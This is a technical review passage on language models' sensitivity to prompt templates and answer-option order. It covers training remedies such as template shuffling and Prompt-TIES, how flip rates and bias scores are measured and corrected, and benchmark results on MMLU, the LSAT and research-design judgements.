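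When a model is trained on a single template, the choice of template also affects how much its score rises. Qwen3-8B scored 8.4 points higher when trained on the first template than on the third. Sadrieh selected the best template for each dataset with hindsight, but this lowered Llama-3.2-1B's score. The two small models had the same best template on only about 30% of datasets.

Using more templates was more dependable. Qwen3-0.6B's score on new tasks rose from 52.1 with one template to 53.2 with two, 53.8 with three and 54.9 with an average of 6.3. Llama-3.2-1B's score rose less evenly, from 48.1 to 52.7, 49.1 and 54.1, and the drop at three templates was probably due to a poor third template. On familiar tasks, both models gained most from the second template and less from each later one.

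Training on several templates also means more training steps, which might account for the gains. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, a companion paper to the thesis, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) checked this by training the small models on one template for five passes. Llama-3.2-1B's score rose from 47.9 to 49.4, compared with 53.1 for shuffled templates. Qwen3-0.6B's rose from 51.4 to 51.9, compared with 55.4. Most of the gain therefore came from the variety of templates.

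The thesis recommends fully shuffling the templates, which gave the highest average score in three of its four models, while the companion paper favours one template per batch, mainly because that raised scores under the worst template in the small models. The differences are small and might not hold if the models were retrained. The statistical tests in the thesis resample questions, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. With a very similar set-up, Qwen3-8B trained with full shuffling scored 59.9 in the thesis and 66.3 in the companion paper. Sadrieh also warns that Qwen3-8B's results in the thesis may be distorted because its output layer was not trained.

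Neither arrangement came close to removing the sensitivity. Averaged over the ten kinds of training, the gap between the best and worst templates was 28.7 points for Llama-3.2-1B (57% of the average score) and 21.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B (34%).

### Why PPCL and CoIN did not carry over

PPCL made Llama-3.2-1B's outputs more consistent than plain shuffling did on familiar templates, but not on new tasks. On familiar templates, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower means more consistent) was 0.024 with PPCL and 0.032 with shuffling. On new tasks, it was 0.088 with PPCL and 0.084 with shuffling, while training on a single template gave the lowest divergence, 0.070. Both Qwen models scored lower on new tasks with PPCL than with training on the first template alone.

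Llama-3.1-8B is an exception. With this model, PPCL had the lowest within-question variance on new tasks of all ten kinds of training, 0.022 compared with 0.031 for shuffling. So the benefit of a consistency loss can carry over to new tasks, but the results give no way to predict when it will.

CoIN averaged 0.3 to 1.4 points below plain shuffling in all four models. The companion paper found one exception, Qwen3-8B, where CoIN had the highest average of any method. CoIN's results are probably weak because its contrastive loss compares representations at the last token of the correct answer, which is part of the text during training. CoIN separated prompts by meaning far better than any other method at that token, but most of this advantage disappeared at the last token of the prompt, where a model has to begin its answer.

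As a possible fix, Sadrieh applied the loss at the last token of the prompt. The representations there separated by meaning, but Llama-3.2-1B's score fell by 0.4 points and Qwen3-0.6B's by 4.4, and neither model became steadier. Across methods, better separation at that token had correlated with higher scores, but training for it directly did not help.

Both methods might do better with more tuning. Sadrieh set the strength of PPCL's penalty on one model and used CoIN's published settings throughout. The thesis also tests only one method of each kind.

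### Conflicting updates

Sadrieh suggests that templates interfere with one another during training. For the same questions, Sadrieh computed a separate gradient for each template, which gives the direction and strength of the change training would make to each parameter. In Llama-3.2-1B, the gradients of at least two templates pointed in opposite directions for 57% of the parameters, and averaging the gradients reduced their length by about a fifth. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 64% and 17.5%. Conflict was greatest in the early layers, which are closest to the wording of the prompt.

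The lost fifth follows from how similar the gradients are. If T gradients have equal length and an average cosine similarity of c, then

Length of the average / length of one gradient = √( (1 + (T − 1)c) / T )

Sadrieh measured a similarity of 0.54. With five templates, the ratio is √(3.16/5), or 0.80.

Losing length is not necessarily harmful, because the parts that cancel are those on which the templates disagree, and a model that ignores wording arguably should not learn them. Some conflict also arises without any change of wording or task. *TIES-Merging* (2023) found opposite signs even among models trained separately on the same task. Comparing gradients from different questions under one template would show how much of the 57% is due to wording.

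The training results moderately support the explanation. Putting all the templates of a question into one batch, which combines their gradients directly, gave a lower average score than full shuffling in every model. But such a batch also contains fewer different questions, which could also lower the score.

### Prompt-TIES, step by step

*TIES-Merging* combines separately trained models by resolving conflicts between their parameter changes. Prompt-TIES does the same with the gradients from different templates, at every update:

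1. Trim. For each template, set the 20% of entries closest to zero to exactly zero.
2. Choose a sign. For each parameter, add up the remaining entries and keep the sign of the total.
3. Average. For each parameter, average only the entries with that sign and ignore the zeros.

The table shows these steps applied to invented updates from three templates for five parameters. With five entries per template, trimming removes one from each, shown in brackets.

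| Parameter | Template A | Template B | Template C | Plain average | Total after trimming | Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3 | (−0.1) | −0.5 | −0.10 | −0.2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | (0.1) | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 5 | (−0.1) | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.33 | −0.9 | −0.45 |

All three templates agree on parameter 1, so nothing changes there. On parameter 2, the plain average is close to zero, while Prompt-TIES drops template A's entry and averages 0.2 and 0.3. The risk is that trimming can leave a single template to set the update, as happens on parameter 3, where only template C remains although template A's entry has the opposite sign.

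Prompt-DARE instead trims a random 20% of entries and multiplies the rest by 1.25 to compensate, then follows the same last two steps. Its results were close to those of Prompt-TIES. The next table compares Prompt-TIES with plain shuffling on the new tasks.

| Model | Training | Variance, shuffled | Variance, Prompt-TIES | Score, shuffled | Score, Prompt-TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | all parameters | 0.114 | 0.067 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
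| Qwen3-0.6B | all parameters | 0.124 | 0.056 | 54.8 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 0.031 | 0.026 | 65.8 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | LoRA | 0.033 | 0.034 | 59.9 | 55.0 |

Variance roughly halved in the two small models, and unlike the gains from shuffling, this reduction carried over to new tasks. But scores under the worst template did not improve. Sadrieh illustrates the change with six questions about cause and effect on which the shuffled Llama-3.2-1B's answers had varied most. Over seven templates, that model got 20 of 42 answers right, and the Prompt-TIES version got 29. The Prompt-TIES version gave the same answer under every template to four of the six questions, though one of those answers was wrong. Sadrieh chose the questions because the first model was unstable on them, so a second model would probably have looked steadier anyway.

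The size of the reduction depends on how one measures it. When the average includes only questions with a perfect score under at least one template, Prompt-TIES reduces variance relative to shuffling by 21% in Llama-3.2-1B and 40% in Qwen3-0.6B, instead of 41% and 55%. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* also reports results under likelihood scoring, where the reductions are only 8% and 2%. Sadrieh argues that likelihood scoring hides real differences in what models write. That objection is fair, but the smaller reductions could also mean that Prompt-TIES mostly stabilizes the form of the reply and has less effect on which answer the model chooses.

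Sadrieh attributes the weak results in the larger models to LoRA. Separately trained LoRA updates don't share a common set of coordinates, so comparing their signs one number at a time can be meaningless. But Prompt-TIES computes all its gradients from the same LoRA matrices, so this explanation may not apply. Model size could be the cause instead, since the larger models had much less variance to remove. The experiment can't separate the effects of LoRA and size, because both large models used LoRA and neither small one did. No model in the thesis has more than 8 billion parameters, and the test answers are short, so it is also unknown whether Prompt-TIES would help a current commercial model or one that writes long answers.

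### From one kind of perturbation to another

The thesis tests new templates that people wrote carefully. Real prompts also contain typing errors and odd phrasing, and a model trained against one of these may still be sensitive to another. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, tested this with programming problems. They perturbed the characters (such as by adding typing errors), words (such as by substituting synonyms) or sentences (such as by translating them into another language and back) in the problem descriptions.

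The table shows how many of 161 problems StarCoderBase-1B, a small model for writing code, solved after each kind of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Tested on perturbed characters | Tested on perturbed words | Tested on perturbed sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| Unperturbed | 14.3% | 18.4% | 18.9% |
| Perturbed characters | 15.6% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Perturbed words | 14.5% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
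| Perturbed sentences | 15.2% | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| A mixture of all three | 16.6% | 18.5% | 19.2% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning of any kind, as in Khan and L's experiment with shuffled options. Training on perturbed characters gave slightly better results on that perturbation than training on unperturbed data, but worse results on the other two. Only training on the mixture did at least as well as training on unperturbed data on all three. A difference of one percentage point amounts to fewer than two problems, so the smaller differences may be noise.

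Liu, Foundjem and colleagues mainly report relative degradation, the percentage of its score that a model loses when the prompt is perturbed. The model trained on perturbed words lost 3.5% when words were perturbed, compared with 13.6% for the model trained on unperturbed prompts. It lost less because its score before perturbation was lower, and it still solved fewer of the perturbed problems than the other model.

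Other recent tests also found some transfer, usually to cases closer to the training data. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, trained models to agree with their own majority answer across several wordings, without using correct answers. Models trained on only some of the wordings also became more accurate and consistent on formats left out of training. This result is better than PPCL's, but it concerns new formats more than new tasks. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) reports that robustness learned on news summaries carried over to summaries of biomedical papers. The gains in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) were slight. With three quarters of the test instructions perturbed, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.5 points higher on MMLU when half its training instructions had been perturbed than when all of them had been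 clean.

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports the widest transfer. The method trains a model to reason about a prompt containing a biasing feature as it would without that feature. Training against one bias also reduced eight others. But the method needs an unbiased version of the prompt, and ordinary prompts can't provide one for position bias because the options always appear in some order. Set-Based Prompting, which hides the order from the model, might provide one.

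## Whether accuracy and stability rise together

Training on shuffled templates improved both accuracy and stability in most of Sadrieh's models, while Prompt-TIES improved stability but lowered accuracy somewhat. These results raise three separate questions: whether more accurate models are also more stable, whether a remedy that raises accuracy also lowers the flip rate, and whether a developer has to give up accuracy to get stability.

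A flip rate of zero is compatible with any accuracy, since a model can be steadily wrong. High accuracy, by contrast, leaves little room for flips. If the answer to a question flips, the model must have answered it wrongly in at least one order. Ok and colleagues turn this into a limit:

Flip rate ≤ K × (1 − A)

If each question has K options and appears in K orders, and A is the average accuracy over those orders, then the model's answer can change between orders on at most K(1 − A) of the questions. With four options, this flip rate is at most 4% for a model that averages 99% accuracy and at most 20% for one that averages 95%. At 75% or below, accuracy no longer limits the flip rate.

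### Accurate models flip less

In an early study of this link, *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) compared questions rather than models. They gave two early open models, GPT-J-6B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, ten classification tasks with a few solved examples in each prompt, then reworded the instruction or reordered the examples. For each question, they calculated the share of altered prompts that produced a different label from the original prompt.

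The models were right less often on questions where this share was high. Averaged over the ten tasks, the correlation ranged from −0.28 to −0.40, depending on the model and the kind of change. Even −0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation, but the models still avoided errors better when they declined the questions with the highest share than when they declined those with a low top probability.

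Chen and colleagues first corrected for models that favoured one label whatever the prompt, because a model that calls every review positive looks stable. The correction roughly doubled measured sensitivity. They also caution that the correlation doesn't establish a cause. Some of their human-written instructions changed the question slightly, for example from whether a review is positive to whether its writer would recommend the product, so not every changed answer was a mistake.

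Ok and colleagues found that the link also holds across whole models, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. The limit above explains some of this correlation, and could explain all of it where the limit applied. But the correlation was still −0.88 on four-option tests where accuracy was 75% or lower, which the limit did not affect. It was −0.89 when they compared a model's flip rate on one benchmark with its accuracy on five others. More accurate models therefore tend to be steadier, and not only because they have fewer wrong answers to flip to.

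### Remedies that improve one without the other

That pattern across models doesn't guarantee that a remedy will improve both accuracy and stability in a single model. Hanna and Feng tested this with GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 20 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and all 1,172 test questions from ARC-Challenge, and rotated the answer options so each one appeared once in every position.

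They compared direct answers with several alternatives. One asked for brief reasoning first. In another, two-stage prompting, the model answers without seeing the options and then, in a second request, picks the option closest to its answer. The table shows the changes on MMLU in percentage points.

| Model | Direct: accuracy | Direct: flip rate | Reasoning: accuracy | Reasoning: flip rate | Two-stage: accuracy | Two-stage: flip rate |
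|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | +7.3 | −7.2 | −0.3 | −7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | +2.3 | −1.1 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | +1.0 | +2.5 | −5.8 | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | +6.5 | −1.5 | +0.3 | −5.3 |

Reasoning clearly improved both accuracy and stability only in GPT-4.1 mini. Llama's accuracy rose almost as much, but its answers still changed on more than half the questions. Two-stage prompting made three models more stable without clearly changing their accuracy, but it did not help Qwen. On ARC-Challenge, it lowered all four models' accuracy and raised the flip rates of Qwen and Llama by about 6 points.

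A baseline of identical runs changes how to interpret the flip rates under reasoning. Hanna and Feng asked 100 of the MMLU questions four times in exactly the same form and counted how often all four answers agreed. The next table shows how often they did not all agree, alongside the flip rate over four orders.

| Model | Direct: four orders | Direct: four identical runs | Reasoning: four orders | Reasoning: four identical runs |
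|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20% | 0% | 13% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | 3% | 21% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 1% | 34% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 10% | 53% | 27% |

Reasoning made all four models less consistent between identical runs. If this inconsistency is subtracted from the flip rate, the remainder is 40% to 60% lower with reasoning in every model, falling from 30 points to 13 for Qwen. The subtraction is rough, because the answer to the same question can change for both reasons and 100 questions is a small sample. Still, it suggests that reasoning reduced the effect of order but added random variation. Users would notice little difference, since the answers change about as often as before.

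Other methods in the comparison removed the effect of order by design, but some had low accuracy. In one, a program matched the model's free answer to the option with the most similar text. The flip rate was zero, but accuracy was only 37% to 47% on MMLU and 43% to 53% on ARC-Challenge. The main problem was that the program failed to recognise correct answers, and it failed in the same way under every order. When a language model matched the same free answers to the options, accuracy on MMLU was between 59% and 83%.

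Hanna and Feng also tested a second method that is unaffected by option order. They showed each model one option at a time, asked for a score from 0 to 100, and took the option with the highest score. This raised accuracy in three of the eight combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in five. Small models often gave two options the same score, and on about a fifth of MMLU questions for Qwen and Llama, an arbitrary tie-break decided whether the answer was right. On MMLU questions with an "all of the above" type of option, every model scored 12 to 23 points lower than with direct answers.

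### How a bias score can fall while the preference stays

With reasoning, Llama's flip rate barely changed, but its RStd, the measure of position bias, fell from 5.6 to 0.8. Someone looking only at RStd would conclude that reasoning had almost eliminated the model's sensitivity.

Ok and colleagues explain how this can happen. They rotate the options of every question so that each option appears once under each letter. If the model always chooses the same option, its answers land once on each letter, so only questions that flip can make one letter more common than another. Phi-3-mini, for instance, answered A in all four rotations of a question about the energy a radiator gives off, and so chose heat, electrical, solar and light in turn.

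Their bias score is the standard deviation of the share of answers each letter receives. It equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew, where the skew is the same standard deviation calculated only on the questions that flip. Both factors can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. The invented figures below show two ways to halve the score.

| Situation | Flip rate | Where flipping answers fall (A, B, C, D) | Positional skew | Bias score |
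|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40% | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 8.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Fewer answers flip | 20% | 40%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 8.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Weaker preference for A | 40% | 32.5%, 22.5%, 22.5%, 22.5% | 4.3 points | 1.7 points |

In the second row, the score fell only because fewer answers flipped. Among the answers that did flip, the preference for A is exactly as strong as before. In the third row, the preference is weaker, but just as many answers flip as before. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

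Ok and colleagues compared base models with their tuned versions. In about one in six of the comparisons where both changes were clear, the bias score and the flip rate moved in opposite directions.

### Which factor each method moves

Ok and colleagues then applied several corrections to the models' answer probabilities. Two of them, PriDe and batch calibration, divide out a general preference for certain letters. For a third, the reversal product, they asked each question with its options in one order and in reverse, multiplied each option's two probabilities, and picked the option with the largest product.

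The table gives the typical proportional change in each factor and the average accuracy gap between the best and worst letters for the correct answer. "Rank changes" is the share of model pairs whose order depends on which rotation the evaluator uses. "Stable-wrong" is the change in the share of questions that get the same wrong answer in every rotation.

| Method | Flip rate | Positional skew | Accuracy gap | Rank changes | Accuracy | Stable-wrong |
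|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 16.7 points | 15.4% | | |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Batch calibration | −3% | −39% | 8.2 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.5 points |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

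PriDe and the reversal product narrow the accuracy gap by similar amounts, but PriDe does not make answers more stable. Under PriDe, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping, but 2.7% started. The reversal product is better for an evaluator who mainly wants reliable rankings, since neither calibration method reduced rank changes.

The reversal product doesn't cancel every preference, however. Suppose a model adds a bonus of 4, on a logarithmic scale, to whichever option is at A. The option that starts at A gets the bonus in the original order, and the option that starts at D gets it in the reverse order. These two have equal totals, but both keep an advantage over the options at B and C, which never get the bonus. This is one reason the skew falls by only about a quarter.

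Some of the added stability also came from the model consistently choosing wrong answers. Under the reversal product, the model stopped flipping on about 16% of questions, settling on the right option for about 10% of all questions and a wrong one for about 6%. Average accuracy rose by less than 3 points because the model had already answered many of these questions correctly in some orders. In nine out of ten cases where it settled on a wrong option, it had already chosen that option most often.

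Ok and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompting and prompts with five solved examples only to check whether their findings held under other ways of obtaining an answer. Their results don't show which factor either kind of prompt changes. Hanna and Feng's figures allow an estimate for reasoning, because RStd also splits into the flip rate and a second factor, which is how much accuracy on the flipping questions varies with the position of the correct answer. For Llama on MMLU, the second factor fell from about 10 points to 1.5 while the flip rate stayed the same. For GPT-4.1 mini, both fell. For Qwen, the second factor rose from about 7 points to 11. Reasoning therefore has no consistent effect on the direction of a model's bias, and a fall in RStd is poor evidence that the model's answers have become more stable.

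### The strongest models on exam questions

Sensitivity to option order can fall to the level of random variation in the best recent models, at least on familiar exams. Ok and colleagues asked three OpenAI models 535 MMLU questions with the answer options in four rotations, and repeated one rotation as a baseline. The most stable model, gpt-6.1-sol, changed 1.6% of its answers between two different orders and 1.7% between two identical requests. For gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 6.7% and 6.2%. Only gpt-6-luna changed its answer clearly more often when the order changed, on 21.0% of questions compared with 16.8% when the order stayed the same. The first two models meet the test for removal set out at the start, though only for option order and only on five subjects.

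*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) reports similar stability on the US law school admission test, whose questions have five options. Ku gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from past tests, once in the original order and once shuffled. The table shows four of them. Its last column comes from a separate experiment with five identical requests.

| Model | Original order | Shuffled | Right only in original order | Right only when shuffled | Same answer in five identical runs |
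|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 3 questions | 2 questions | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 5 questions | 6 questions | 91.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 32 questions | 32 questions | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 150 questions | 158 questions | 35.3% |

QwQ-32B's two scores are identical even though its answers switched between right and wrong on 64 questions, because the gains and losses cancelled exactly. The small distilled model changed on 30% of questions, while its score moved by less than a point. Ku takes the even balance of gains and losses as a sign of random answering, but preferences that vary by question can also produce that balance. The repeated runs make Ku's reading more plausible, because even when nothing had changed, the small model gave the same answer all five times on barely a third of the questions.

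Rewording made little difference either. Ku compared a minimal prompt, a detailed prompt that described an expert and a method, and a prompt that allowed only a letter in reply. On the 1,037 questions, no large model's accuracy varied by more than 0.8 points. But the perfect score in the title depends on presentation or luck. Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions on the newest test correctly with the minimal prompt. It missed one with the detailed prompt, three with the letter-only prompt and one when Ku shuffled the options.

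Turning off the reasoning phase lowered accuracy on the larger set by 3.4 points for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. Ku didn't shuffle the options in that condition, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning made these models stable. Some models' training data may also have included the 1,037 older questions, although most models scored about as well on the newest test.

### Simple tasks, asked repeatedly

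*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, contains 544 text and image prompts that most people can answer, grouped in families of four related prompts. The top five of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get all four prompts in a family right.

Much of that drop could occur without any sensitivity to wording. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each attempt would get four in a row right only 88.5% of the time, even if all four prompts were identical. The stricter measure also includes repeated attempts. The lowest of the five models scored 80.5% on it, which would be impossible with one attempt per prompt, because errors on 4% of the prompts can cause at most 16% of the four-prompt families to fail. The 85.8% therefore combines random variation with the effect of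 changing the prompt. An evaluator could separate the two by comparing results on four related prompts with results from an equal number of attempts at a single prompt.

Most of the remaining errors have little to do with phrasing. Visual perception tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less on these tasks than on text. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models failed it in four attempts. This helps the benchmark expose unreliable answers, but it overstates how often such models fail on easy questions in general.

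### Order effects in difficult judgements

Strong models are still sensitive to order when the task is hard. For *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine-learning papers and inserted one methodological flaw into a copy of each. For each of the benchmark's 1,858 pairs, a model chooses the sounder design, then chooses again with the order reversed.

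Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 66% of the time but was right in both orders on only 43% of pairs. With two choices, this means its answer changed with the order on about 46% of pairs, twice the difference between those figures. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 were right 86% to 88% of the time, and in both orders on 78% to 79% of pairs, so their answers changed on roughly one pair in six. (Fable 5 declined some pairs, and its score uses Opus 5's answers for those.) The newer models are both more accurate and more stable, as expected from the pattern across open models.

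When a model was right in only one order, that order usually put the original design first. These correct answers were seldom lucky guesses, since Opus 4.6's explanation identified the inserted flaw in 92% of such cases. It could evidently recognise the flaw, but the order affected whether it treated the flaw as decisive. In the other order, models sometimes defended the same feature as standard practice or as a sign of rigour.

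Ebadian and colleagues varied the reasoning effort on 1,000 pairs. Every model with an adjustable setting was right in both orders more often as it wrote more, though the gains were smaller at the top end. Earlier results linked longer reasoning to stronger position bias, but they compared easy questions with hard ones, while this experiment varied effort on the same pairs. More effort didn't make up for a weaker model, since Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their highest.

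The benchmark probably exaggerates order effects. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a group of models had solved in both orders, so models' answers are more likely to change with order on the pairs that remain. They also sampled each answer once, so some of the changes between orders are random. And human reviewers' verdicts suggest that about 14% of the pairs have no clear right answer.

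### What stability costs

In these experiments, how much accuracy a model loses when a method makes it more stable depends mainly on how the method achieves that stability. The table compares accuracy with and without each method. The ranges in the first four rows cover Hanna and Feng's four models on both benchmarks.

| Method | Effect on order sensitivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer matched to an option by a text-similarity program | Removed | −22 to −44 points |
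| Each option scored separately | Removed | −6.8 to +1.4 points |
| Majority vote over the rotations | Removed for those rotations | +0.3 to +3.4 points |
| Majority vote with reasoning | Removed for those rotations | +1.5 to +11.6 points |
| Each research design scored separately | Removed | −4 to −19 points |
| Reversal product | Flip rate down 42% | +2.8 points |
| PriDe | Flip rate unchanged | +0.5 points |

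The largest losses in accuracy come from methods that withhold information the model could use. Ebadian and colleagues had models score each research design separately, which rules out order effects. Every model was less accurate than when it compared the two designs directly, and the best reached only 68.8%. Opus 4.6 lost the least, presumably because order effects had already lowered its accuracy so much in direct comparison. Judging a design alone is also harder, so the added stability doesn't account for all of the loss.

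Results with Set-Based Prompting and redesigned attention showed that blocking comparisons between options doesn't always lower accuracy this much. The drop seems to depend on whether the task requires comparing options directly and whether the model has been trained on the new format.

Methods that combine answers from several orders improved both accuracy and stability. A majority vote with reasoning was the most accurate of Hanna and Feng's methods in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, and raised Llama's accuracy on MMLU from 59.1% to 70.7%. Without reasoning, the vote added only 2.8 points. Voting with reasoning takes more computation because it requires four requests per question and each request produces more text.

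Even after a vote over four option orders picks an answer, the model may give a different one under an order the vote didn't include. Ok and colleagues ran some of their open models on all 24 orders of four options. The average flip rate was 47%, compared with 38% over the four rotations. Of the questions whose answers stayed the same across the rotations, about one in ten flipped under another balanced set of four orders.
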